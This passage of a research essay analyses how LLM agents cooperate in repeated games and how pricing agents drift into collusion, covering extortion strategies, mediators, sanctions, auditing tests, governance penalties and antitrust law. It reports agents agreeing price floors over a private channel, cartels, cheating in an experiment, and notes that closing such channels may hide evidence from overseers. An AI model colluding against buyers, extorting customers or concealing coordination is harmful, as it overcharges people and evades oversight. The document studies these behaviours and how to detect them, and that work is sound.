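Let δ be the weight a player puts on the next round, the role that γ plays in a Markov game. It can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be another round. A player who always contributes gets 2 per round, worth 2 ÷ (1 − δ) in total. A player who defects now gets 2.5 once and then 1 in every later round. Contributing is at least as good when

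2 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 2.5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3.

The threat is credible because keeping is the best reply once everyone else has stopped contributing.

With n players and a multiplier of k, the same comparison gives

δ ≥ (n − k) ÷ [k(n − 1)].

For 64 players and a multiplier of 2, the threshold for δ is 62 ÷ 126, or about 0.49, and it stays below 0.5 however large the group becomes. Players need very little patience to meet it. If δ is the chance of another round, the game only has to last about two rounds on average.

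Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the one-shot game, repetition can sustain that outcome when another round is likely enough. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium, however, and repetition can sustain a cartel in the same way.

### Why large groups need to see who defected

This calculation implies that cooperation should be only slightly harder for 64 players than for four. But it assumes that everyone notices every defection and nobody defects by accident.

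Suppose each contribution fails by accident 1% of the time. In a group of four, all contributions arrive in 96% of rounds, and the first failure comes after about 25 rounds on average. In a group of 64, they all arrive in only 53% of rounds, so permanent retaliation would typically begin by the second or third round.

The players could ignore small shortfalls, but then a lone defector would escape. In the group of 64, one defection lowers everybody's share of the pool only from 2 to 1.97. If the others notice a defection with probability p and never react to false alarms, contributing pays when

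p × (k − 1) × δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1 − k/n.

If players notice one defection in ten, the threshold for δ rises to 0.83 with four players and 0.91 with 64. If they notice one in a hundred, the threshold with 64 players is 0.99.

Retaliation is also hard to limit to the defector. A player in the group of 64 who stops contributing to punish one defector takes 0.03 from that defector and 0.03 from each of 62 innocent players, while saving 0.97 for itself. Observers would take it for another free-rider. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* makes the same general point, that an individual has very limited control over its co-players in a large group, which is a serious problem when players make mistakes. For the operator of a large shared service, how long users will stay therefore matters less than whether the operator can trace heavy use to an account and act against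 that account alone.

### How one player can steer a selfish partner

In a two-player game, each player knows who defected. The simplest way to influence a partner is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. It won a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes its successors, beginning with generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection. Forgiveness helps because a single accidental defection can leave two tit-for-tat players punishing each other in turn. Next came win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly.

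In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found that one player can control much more than this. Their "zero-determinant" strategies look only at the previous round, yet they force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. An extortionate version enforces

(A's average payoff − 1) = χ × (B's average payoff − 1),

where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1.

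Take the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, which pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 to a lone defector and 0 to a lone cooperator. Player A can enforce χ = 2 like this:

| Last round | A's payoff | B's payoff | Chance that A cooperates next | Change in A's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Only A cooperated | 0 | 4 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Only B cooperated | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
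| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the last column equals 0.1 × [(A's payoff − 1) − 2 × (B's payoff − 1)]. Over a long game, A's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so the changes in the last column must average zero. Whatever strategy B uses, the expression in square brackets must therefore average zero too, which is the relationship A wanted.

If B always defects, both players average 1. If B cooperates at random half the time, B averages 1.57 and A averages 2.14. If B always cooperates, B averages 2.14 and A averages 3.29. A selfish B that learns from its payoffs therefore has a reason to always cooperate, even though A gets two-thirds of the gain.

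B can refuse to go along with this by playing tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat enforces equal long-run payoffs, while A's extortion strategy makes A's gain over the baseline twice B's. Both conditions can hold only if each player gets exactly 1, so extortion earns A nothing above the baseline. "Unbending" strategies develop this idea. They are fixed replies against which an extortioner earns most by offering an equal split. While B refuses, it gets 1 instead of the 2.14 it could have had. Refusing makes sense only if A can learn, or if A's owner will notice the poor results and change its settings.

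A generous zero-determinant strategy measures payoffs from mutual cooperation instead:

(A's average payoff − 3) = χ × (B's average payoff − 3).

Here A bears the larger part of any shortfall. With χ = 2, if B always defects, B gets 1.86 and A gets 0.71. If B always cooperates, both get 3. B still does better by cooperating, and the pair can now reach the best total.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs that used one strategy or the other. When the game was long enough and the players knew their opponent was a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. Over half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have paid. People eventually learned to cooperate with both types at similar rates. An AI agent facing a human customer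 may be in the same position, because the customer knows it is a machine and may see no point in punishing it to change its behavior.

Extortion does worse when it becomes common. Two extortioners with χ = 2 would each demand twice the other's gain, so both would end up with a payoff of 1. *The Art of War* cites work by Adami and Hintze showing that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations, but can be effective if players identify their opponents and adjust to them. A developer that sells many copies of one agent should therefore test it against copies of itself as well as against other agents.

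*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that performed well across diverse conditions, so none is a safe default. An extortioner may also be difficult to spot. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the definition requires a precise algebraic relationship between the extortioner's probabilities of cooperating, and an operator usually has only a short, noisy record of moves to estimate them from.

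### Handing the move to a mediator

A mediator can produce cooperation even among agents that meet once and never pay each other. Agents choose whether to let the mediator move for them, and it follows a rule that everyone can read in advance. In the four-player public goods game, the mediator might contribute every agent's unit if all four delegate, and otherwise let each agent that delegated keep its unit.

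Delegating is then never worse than keeping. If the other three delegate, an agent gets 2 by delegating too and 1 by keeping its unit. If any of the others doesn't delegate, the mediator keeps the agent's unit for it, just as the agent would have done itself. An agent can therefore delegate without trusting the other agents, as long as it trusts the mediator.

Under this rule, one refusal or dropped connection ends cooperation for everyone. In a group of 64, the mediator could instead contribute whenever at least 60 agents delegate. Four agents could then stay out and keep their units without ending cooperation. They would get 2.875 each, while the 60 who delegate would get 1.875. None of those 60 would leave, because the number delegating would fall below the threshold and the leaver would get 1. The arrangement is stable and almost fully efficient, but it permanently gives the higher payoff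 to whichever four agents refused first.

### Comparing the mechanisms with language models

The contract results of Tewolde and colleagues come from CoopEval, which also tests repetition, reputation and mediators on the same models and games. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, the Trust game and a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers ran every combination of models, except in the reputation tests, where they paired players at random.

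Under repetition, the same players faced each other repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players got new partners each round and saw how those partners had recently behaved. In a fuller version, they also saw what those partners' earlier partners had done. Players drafted and voted on mediators as they did on contracts, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator.

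The table shows payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from full cooperation. I calculated the figures for single games from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | All four games | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
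| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 22.7 | – |
| Reputation, shorter record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32.1 | – |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 58.7 | 99.2 |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 69.5 | 100 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80.1 | 99.9 |

Contracts did best overall, followed by mediators, though repetition did best in the Trust game. Theory does not explain these differences, since every mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium. With grim trigger, repetition needs a δ of at least 0.25 in the Traveler's Dilemma, 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods game, and 0.625 in the Trust game. The experiments used a δ of 0.8.

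GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, even when they knew they would probably meet the same players again. Under the reputation mechanism, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected in the first round of these games 50% to 100% of the time. Players who cooperate only with cooperators cannot recover from such a start unless someone forgives the early defections.

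The models punished defection more readily than they rewarded cooperation. Under the reputation mechanism, they defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

Reputation also worked better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the condition on δ predicts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the shorter record, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. Each condition was repeated only three times, so this trend could be partly noise. Still, it gives little sign that the models were weighing future losses against present gains, although they often wrote about influencing their partners.

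Mediators failed for different reasons. In the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, 80–89% of the proposed rules made it an equilibrium for every player to delegate, but proposals were noticeably worse in the other two games. GPT-4o and Qwen also didn't reliably delegate to a good mediator once the group had chosen one. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

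The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs gradually took over the population. Without a mechanism, this selection removed the little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it removed the models that used the mechanism badly, and cooperation became almost universal. This is encouraging, because market pressure would favour cooperative agents when such a mechanism is in place. But the games had only two or three players, and the simulation included only six existing models, so nobody could introduce an agent built to exploit the mechanism.

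### Who runs the mediator

In CoopEval, software followed the winning mediator's rule exactly and charged the agents nothing. Outside an experiment, a company would probably run the mediator, as a navigation service chooses routes for drivers who follow its directions. The company would see every move the agents delegated to it, and an error in its system could affect all the agents at once.

A monopoly mediator would also have considerable bargaining power. Each agent in the four-player game gains 1 from delegation, so the mediator could charge each of them 0.99, keeping nearly all the benefit of cooperation while leaving them slightly better off than with no mediator. Competition between mediators might reduce the fee, but it could also split the group so that no mediator acted for all four agents.

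Besides the published rule, agents need evidence that the operator followed it, such as a log of who delegated and what move the mediator made for each of them. Without this evidence, an operator could secretly keep a favoured client's unit while contributing everybody else's.

### False accusations and new names

Reputation came last in CoopEval, and it is also the mechanism that depends most on accurate records. Suppose Ann defects against Bob because Bob defected earlier. If Cath sees only Ann's last move, she will think Ann is a cheat and defect against her. Dan may then do the same to Cath, so Ann's justified punishment of Bob can set off a chain of unjustified ones.

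The theoretical remedy is the "standing" rule, under which a player loses its good standing only by defecting when all its partners are in good standing, so Ann keeps hers. To apply this rule, Cath must know how Bob behaved earlier, and possibly how Bob's partners behaved too. The fuller record in CoopEval included some of this information, but the models cooperated less with it than with the shorter record. An operator might do better to work out each agent's standing centrally and show only the result, though Tewolde and colleagues leave that design to future work.

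A central scorer has to judge disputes and will sometimes be wrong, but short penalties limit the damage. In the four-player public goods game with δ at 0.8, if everyone stops contributing for one round after a defection, the defector gains 0.5 now and loses 0.8 in present value, so one round is enough to deter defection. With 64 players, two rounds are enough. With these penalties, the group loses one or two rounds of cooperation after a false accusation, whereas under grim trigger it would lose all future cooperation. If defections often go unnoticed, penalties have to be longer, so mistakes do more harm.

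An agent with a bad record may return under a new name. If the others cooperate with newcomers, an agent in the four-player game can defect every round, change its name each time, and get 2.5 per round, while an honest member gets 2. A non-refundable charge of more than 0.5 for each new identity removes this gain, because the defector pays it every round and an honest agent pays it only once. With 64 players, the charge must exceed 0.97.

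This trick would have been especially profitable against the models in CoopEval, which treated partners with no history better than partners that had just cooperated. An operator that relies on reputation should check for this before launch by giving the same agent a blank record in some trials and a good one in others. Charging for names keeps out honest newcomers with little money, and it doesn't stop someone who takes over accounts or machines that other people have paid for.

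### Paying to punish

Sanctions can target a single defector, whereas withholding a contribution affects the whole group. But the punisher usually gives up some of its own payoff while the whole group benefits, so a selfish agent would prefer to leave punishment to others. Economists call this a second-order dilemma.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In every round, each agent first chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or use for sanctions. Each token spent on another member either gave that member 1 token or took away 3. The prompts set no goal, and the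 researchers reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation or take revenge on a particular punisher.

In principle, agents could make contributing nothing unprofitable by spending little on punishment. If all seven join the sanctioning group, an agent that contributes nothing saves about 15.4 tokens compared with contributing all 20, but loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token on punishing it.

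The models mostly chose not to punish. The table compares some of them with people in an earlier experiment on which the researchers based theirs:

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
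| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did, with almost no punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether such models understand deterrence or simply favor positive exchanges, and they worry about how stable this cooperation would be. Their concern is reasonable because every group consisted of copies of one model. GPT-4o never punished, but nobody in its groups free-rode, so the experiment doesn't show how it would respond to a persistent free-rider.

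Punishment can also leave a group worse off. Each punishment takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, so it destroys 4, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. The agents using o3-mini with high reasoning contributed well over half their tokens but earned an average of only 37 per round. They would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed or punished. This result comes from a single run, because of the cost, so it can't establish how often sanctions do this much harm.

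The rules also let free-riders punish contributors. An operator could allow sanctions only against agents whose recorded contribution falls below a set level, which would protect cooperators as long as the records are accurate. The operator could also hide who imposed each sanction. Reshuffling the labels had a similar effect here because a punished agent could not find its punisher in the next round.

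The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and later tests of other models found little general link between reasoning and selfishness. The experiment is now more useful as a way to test newer models than as a guide to how they will behave.

Agents may also oppose cheating when they cannot punish it. In a 2026 mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind, 24 agents opposed cheating and 14 cheated. The objectors had no power to punish, so the result is evidence that agents will speak up for a norm, but not that they would make sacrifices to enforce it or that enforcement would have worked.

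### Choosing what agents see of one another

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, found that in games where agents are tempted to free-ride or crowd a resource, cooperation declined as agents saw more. This may be surprising, since retaliation, reputation and sanctions all require agents to know who did what.

Ten copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, played six games for 20 rounds each. By default, an agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. After the first round, the researchers added links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. The number of links ranged from 0 to 90, which was enough for every agent to see every other agent's actions. The agents couldn't send messages. Each condition ran 12 times.

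| Game | Welfare with no links | Welfare with all 90 links |
|---|---|---|
| Trying an unknown option whose value is the same for everyone | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guessing numbers that must add up to a hidden total | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag Hunt in which all ten must cooperate | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods game | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Public goods game with a minimum total | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Choosing whether to visit a bar that may be crowded | 192 | 125 |

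Payoffs are on different scales, so only the two figures in each row are comparable. Links helped in the first two games, made no clear difference in Stag Hunt, and hurt in the last three. In the ordinary public goods game, players achieved about 66% of the possible gain without links and about 29% with them.

The agents appear to have copied what they saw. In five of the games, an agent's next move shifted more towards the previous moves of agents it could observe than towards those of agents it could not. In the bar game, agents moved away from what they saw others do, as expected when everyone wants to avoid a crowd. In the public goods game, the behaviour that spread was mostly low contribution.

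This is consistent with the case for observing defectors. With ten players and the multiplier of 5 used here, grim trigger would sustain contributions for any δ above 0.11, and the agents already knew how far the pool had fallen short. The links also showed them who had defected, but they had no way to sanction a particular defector. They could only contribute less themselves, which looks the same whether the motive is punishment or imitation. The results suggest that naming defectors without a targeted sanction can reduce cooperation. An experiment that varied visibility and sanctions separately could test this.

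The pattern of who could see whom also mattered. Ilami and Heydari compared four networks with 40 links each. In all three games where links did harm, the worst network was a "barbell", two tightly linked groups joined by a narrow bridge. Welfare was 13–33% lower than in the best network, where a few well-connected agents acted as hubs. The researchers suspect that free-riding became established within each group, but they do not claim to have isolated the cause because the four networks differed in several ways. In the games where links did no harm, the choice of network made little or no difference.

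The main limitation is that all the agents were copies of one small model. Ilami and Heydari present the pattern as a regularity in that population, and a model that retaliates more deliberately might respond differently to visibility. They also ran only three games of each type, the fewest that could show even a borderline statistically significant difference between types. Before deciding whether to publish a list of each agent's recent usage to everyone, an operator can easily run the same test on its own agents by showing some groups the list and others only the total.

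## Checking that cooperation has not become collusion

The methods that help agents share a fishery can also help sellers collude to overcharge their customers. An operator who measures only the agents' own payoffs would count a cartel as a success.

### Whose welfare counts

Most of the research uses a Bertrand market, in which firms choose prices and customers decide how much to buy from each. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a version from earlier work in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) is 1.473. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.925.

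The table follows from their demand formula. Buyers' surplus is the difference between what the products are worth to buyers and what they pay.

| | Both firms charge 1.473 | Both firms charge 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each firm | 22.3 | 33.8 |
| Profit of both firms | 44.6 | 67.5 |
| Buyers' surplus | 71.5 | 32.7 |
| Total for firms and buyers | 116.1 | 100.2 |

If one firm charges the low price and the other charges the high one, the first earns 36.8 and the second 11.8. With these two prices to choose from, the firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They solve it by both charging the high price, which raises their combined earnings, the usual measure of social welfare in game theory, from 44.6 to 67.5. But buyers lose more than the firms gain, so the total including buyers falls by about 16. The agents behave the same way under both measures, so evaluators have to decide in advance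 whose welfare to count.

### The profit-gain index

Economists often measure how far sellers have moved from competition towards monopoly with the profit-gain index:

(observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If competitive profit is 100, monopoly profit is 200 and the sellers earn 170, the index is 70 ÷ 100 = 0.7. A value of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. Sellers in a price war can score below 0.

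The index depends on two benchmarks, which are known exactly in a simulation but have to be derived from estimates of costs and demand in a real market. An auditor who wrongly puts competitive profit at 140 would get 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5 for the same sellers.

The index also measures what sellers gain, which can differ from what buyers lose. In the market above, it is about 0.8 whether both firms charge 1.74 or both charge 2.10, which is above the monopoly price. Buyers purchase 85 units at the first price and 57 at the second. An auditor should therefore report prices alongside the index.

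### Learning algorithms: strategy or slow learning?

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each price will eventually earn in each situation. According to Fish and colleagues, the programs learned something like a reward-punishment scheme, in which if one program cut its price, the other responded with price cuts that faded over several rounds.

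Critics doubted that this would matter in practice, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them. Others doubted that the behavior was strategic. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that some of these patterns come from imperfect exploration. A program that stops trying low prices too early never learns that undercutting is profitable, so its prices stay high without any threat of retaliation.

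Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) give the sceptics some support in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the products are identical and the cheaper seller takes all the customers. After 10 million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include the UCB algorithm had become competitive. But pairs that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000 rounds to get there, which is about 68 years at one price change an hour.

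The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm chooses the price that might plausibly earn the most, given the results so far. When two copies played each other, prices ended 93% of the way from cost to the price ceiling. The algorithm does not model how its price affects a rival's later behaviour, so it can't have been deterring price cuts by threatening to retaliate. High prices alone are therefore weak evidence that agents are pricing strategically, even when the prices last.

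These results do not settle whether Calvano's programs were failing to explore or punishing price cuts, since his sellers offered different products and a small price cut did not win the whole market. The better test is to force one seller to cut its price and see whether the other retaliates and then returns to the high price. Buyers pay too much either way, but the remedy differs. Sellers that fail to explore may need a better algorithm, whereas sellers that punish price cuts will probably keep doing so until it becomes unprofitable.

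### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need the long training that made Q-learning look impractical. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, and could leave notes for its next turn. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a program.

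Every agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit. One version of the prompt added an instruction not to undermine profitability, while the other added that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. In 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought the sellers close to monopoly profit. Under the second, each firm's profit averaged about 28.6 over the last 50 rounds, a profit-gain index of 0.55.

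In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. Each firm averaged a profit of 27.19, against benchmarks of 22.29 and 33.75, so the index is 4.90 ÷ 11.46 = 0.43. The average price had moved further, about 70% of the way to the monopoly price. The index is lower probably because sellers in some runs charged so much that they reduced their own profits, or charged different prices from each other.

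Fish and colleagues also looked for a cause by rewinding finished runs to an early round, replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and letting it choose a price again. This raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions. On this evidence, fear of a price war seems to be a small part of the explanation.

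When agents with different prompts competed, the one told about undercutting charged less and earned more, but prices stayed above the competitive level. A seller can therefore profit from a more aggressive prompt while its competitor keeps the cautious one, even though the two sellers earn more in total when both use the cautious prompt.

The effect depends on the model. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, though only about 5% exceeded the monopoly price. Under the second prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive price.

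Whether prices stay high also depends on how a seller connects the model to the market. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they set one price every round from a raw history that included their rival's prices. Agents that worked from a summary and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 rounds drifted towards competition. The set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference matters. Still, an auditor who reads only the prompt and the model's name may miss the cause of high prices.

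### Price floors by the third round

In August 2026, Anthropic ran a Bertrand game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit and paying the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. Models also formed cartels in the Vending-Bench Arena simulation.

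Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because sellers of identical products also charge the same price, just above wholesale, when competition is fierce. Anthropic doesn't report the game's prices or profits, so nobody can calculate the index to tell collusion from competition.

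The private channel at least left a record that anyone could read. If an operator closes it, that evidence may disappear while prices stay high.

### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing products or customers among themselves. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language models did this in a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Each of the two firms could make one of two goods for 40 a unit and the other for 50. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who ran their own experiments in the same setting, describe firms that each made about 80 units of their cheaper good and 5 of the other.

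This looks like a cartel, but the arithmetic is less clear. The price of each good is 100 minus half its total output:

| Outcome | Output of each good, low-cost firm and high-cost firm | Price | Profit of each firm per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Monopoly | 60 and 0 | 70 | 1,800 |
| Division of the kind reported | 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 |

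Under the reported division, buyers would pay less than at the competitive benchmark, and the profit-gain index would be about −0.02. Each firm mostly makes the good it can produce more cheaply, and together they produce too much to earn monopoly profits. The division could still hurt buyers later if each firm cut its output once it was alone in its market. But an auditor who measures only concentration would judge this division harmful even though it left buyers better off.

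### Detecting collusion from prices

A common test is whether sellers respond to each other's prices. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depended on its own previous price and on its competitor's. For the prompt that produced near-monopoly profits, the competitor's coefficient was 0.103, so when the competitor cut its price by 1, the agent tended to cut its own by about 0.10 in the next round. For the other prompt, the coefficient was 0.022. These figures fit the idea that punishing price cuts more strongly supports higher prices.

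In Garra's replication with DeepSeek, the coefficient was larger for the prompt that led to lower prices. It was 0.165 for that prompt, whose average price was below the competitive level, and 0.077 for the prompt with high prices. Sellers also follow each other's prices when they compete, because a firm that ignores a rival's price cut loses customers. The test can show that sellers react to one another, but it can't show on its own that they collude.

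Forcing one agent to cut its price is a more informative test. An operator can rewind a simulated market, as Fish and colleagues did, lower one agent's price and compare what follows with the original run. If the rival cuts its price far below what would be profitable and later returns to the old level, it is probably punishing the cut. If it moves to its most profitable reply, ordinary competition explains the response. Rewinding only works in a simulation, so sellers should test their agents this way before deployment.

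A useful first check is whether an agent can find the monopoly price when it has no competitor. In the original study, GPT-4 did this in all three runs, while GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and two Claude models of the time never did. An agent that fails this test may set low prices only because it can't work out more profitable ones, and an upgrade could change that.

### Warnings, damages and new competitors

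Garra compared three remedies, running each seven times under the prompt that produced the highest prices. The index here uses prices instead of profits.

| Remedy | Price-based index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Additional seller with random prices | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

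The damages remedy subtracted a penalty from each firm's profit. The penalty grew with the firm's accumulated overcharge and with the chance of detection, which rose with prices. The agents saw only their reduced profits, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator. The additional seller, which chose prices at random around the old competitive price, had the largest effect, but someone would have to run a real business to provide it. Each remedy had seven runs, so the order of the remedies is more believable than the exact figures.

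Using different models is a less promising remedy for collusion. In experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, pairs of models from different companies divided the market about as much as pairs of identical models. Hiding information doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw its rival's prices with one that did not. The first could set a high price, and the second could learn from its own profits to price just below it, so both prices could remain above cost.

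### A public rulebook with penalties

*Institutional AI* tested a more elaborate remedy called a governance graph, a public file that lists the standings a firm can have, the evidence that moves a firm between them, and the penalty attached to each. A firm starts as active and can then receive a warning, a fine and finally a suspension. Fines begin at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A firm can return to good standing after a period of good conduct.

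A program called the Oracle looks for signs of collusion, such as high concentration, firms that specialise and firms whose output changes together. It applies fixed thresholds and does not use a language model. Another program, the Controller, imposes only the penalties that the file allows and records each one in a permanent log. Every firm's prompt includes its current standing and advice on how to improve it.

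As with fines in the public goods game, the paper's condition for deterrence is that the expected penalty at least matches the gain from breaking the rule. In the market above, full monopoly gains each firm 1,800 − 1,444 = 356 per round. A first fine of 35% of the 1,800 would be 630, so the chance of being fined would have to be at least 356 ÷ 630, or 57%, to offset one round's gain. If firms collude for five rounds before being penalized, the expected penalty has to at least match the gain from all five.

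The researchers compared markets with no rules, markets where the prompt merely prohibited collusion, and markets under the governance graph. They ran 90 simulations of each, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and pairs of these. They graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

| | No rules | Prohibition in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
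| Average grade | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The governance graph lowered the average grade for every model and pair. The prohibition alone had little effect, and GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with it than without it. The graph issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and penalised at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. Deterrence was therefore far from complete, and many firms changed their behaviour only after a penalty, if at all.

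A more serious problem is that the grades are based on concentration and specialisation, not on prices or profits. The division would count as severe collusion even though buyers paid 57.5 instead of 63.3. At the competitive benchmark, the two firms would together earn about 2,889 a round, so their average total profit of 79,829 without rules equals about 28 rounds of competitive profit. The agents could see 30 rounds of history. If the runs lasted at least that long, the supposedly collusive firms earned less than they would have by competing. The paper's measure of excess profit doesn't resolve this, because it appears to compare a whole run with a single benchmark round.

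The experiment shows that public penalties can change how language models behave when a prohibition does not, but it is much weaker evidence that the penalties protected buyers. The firms were also graded on the same kinds of signals that brought fines, so they had a reason to improve those signals whatever happened to prices. An operator who adopts a governance graph should also tie its penalties to estimated overcharges, and check the result with a measure that does not affect the penalties.

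### What competition law prohibits

Current law offers little help against agents that keep prices high without an agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and American courts have long allowed firms to follow one another's prices independently. Daniel Glad, the Justice Department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, confirmed in his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code* that the law still requires a meeting of minds. If two sellers each deploy a language model in good faith and the models learn to avoid price wars, it is hard to identify a meeting of minds.

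The legal position changes when competitors share a pricing system. Lawyers call the system a hub and the firms its spokes. If the firms also have an agreement with one another, courts can treat the arrangement as illegal in itself, without studying its effects in detail, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. In December 2024 a court in Seattle allowed such a claim to proceed against the software company Yardi. Courts dismissed two similar cases about hotel prices, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels.

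According to Mondaq's *Collusion by Code*, the Justice Department argued in March 2025 that competitors' joint use of a pricing algorithm can be illegal in itself, even if they use it differently.

The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is a practical example of limits on shared information. Since November 2025, RealPage may use only rental data that are at least twelve months old, and may not report rents for any area smaller than a state. A court-appointed monitor checks its compliance. These terms stop landlords from learning one another's current prices through the software, but they would not stop agents from reading prices in public listings.

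No court has yet applied criminal law to the use of pricing algorithms, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools*. A 2015 case ended in a plea deal, and the Justice Department considered criminal charges over rental software before choosing a civil case.

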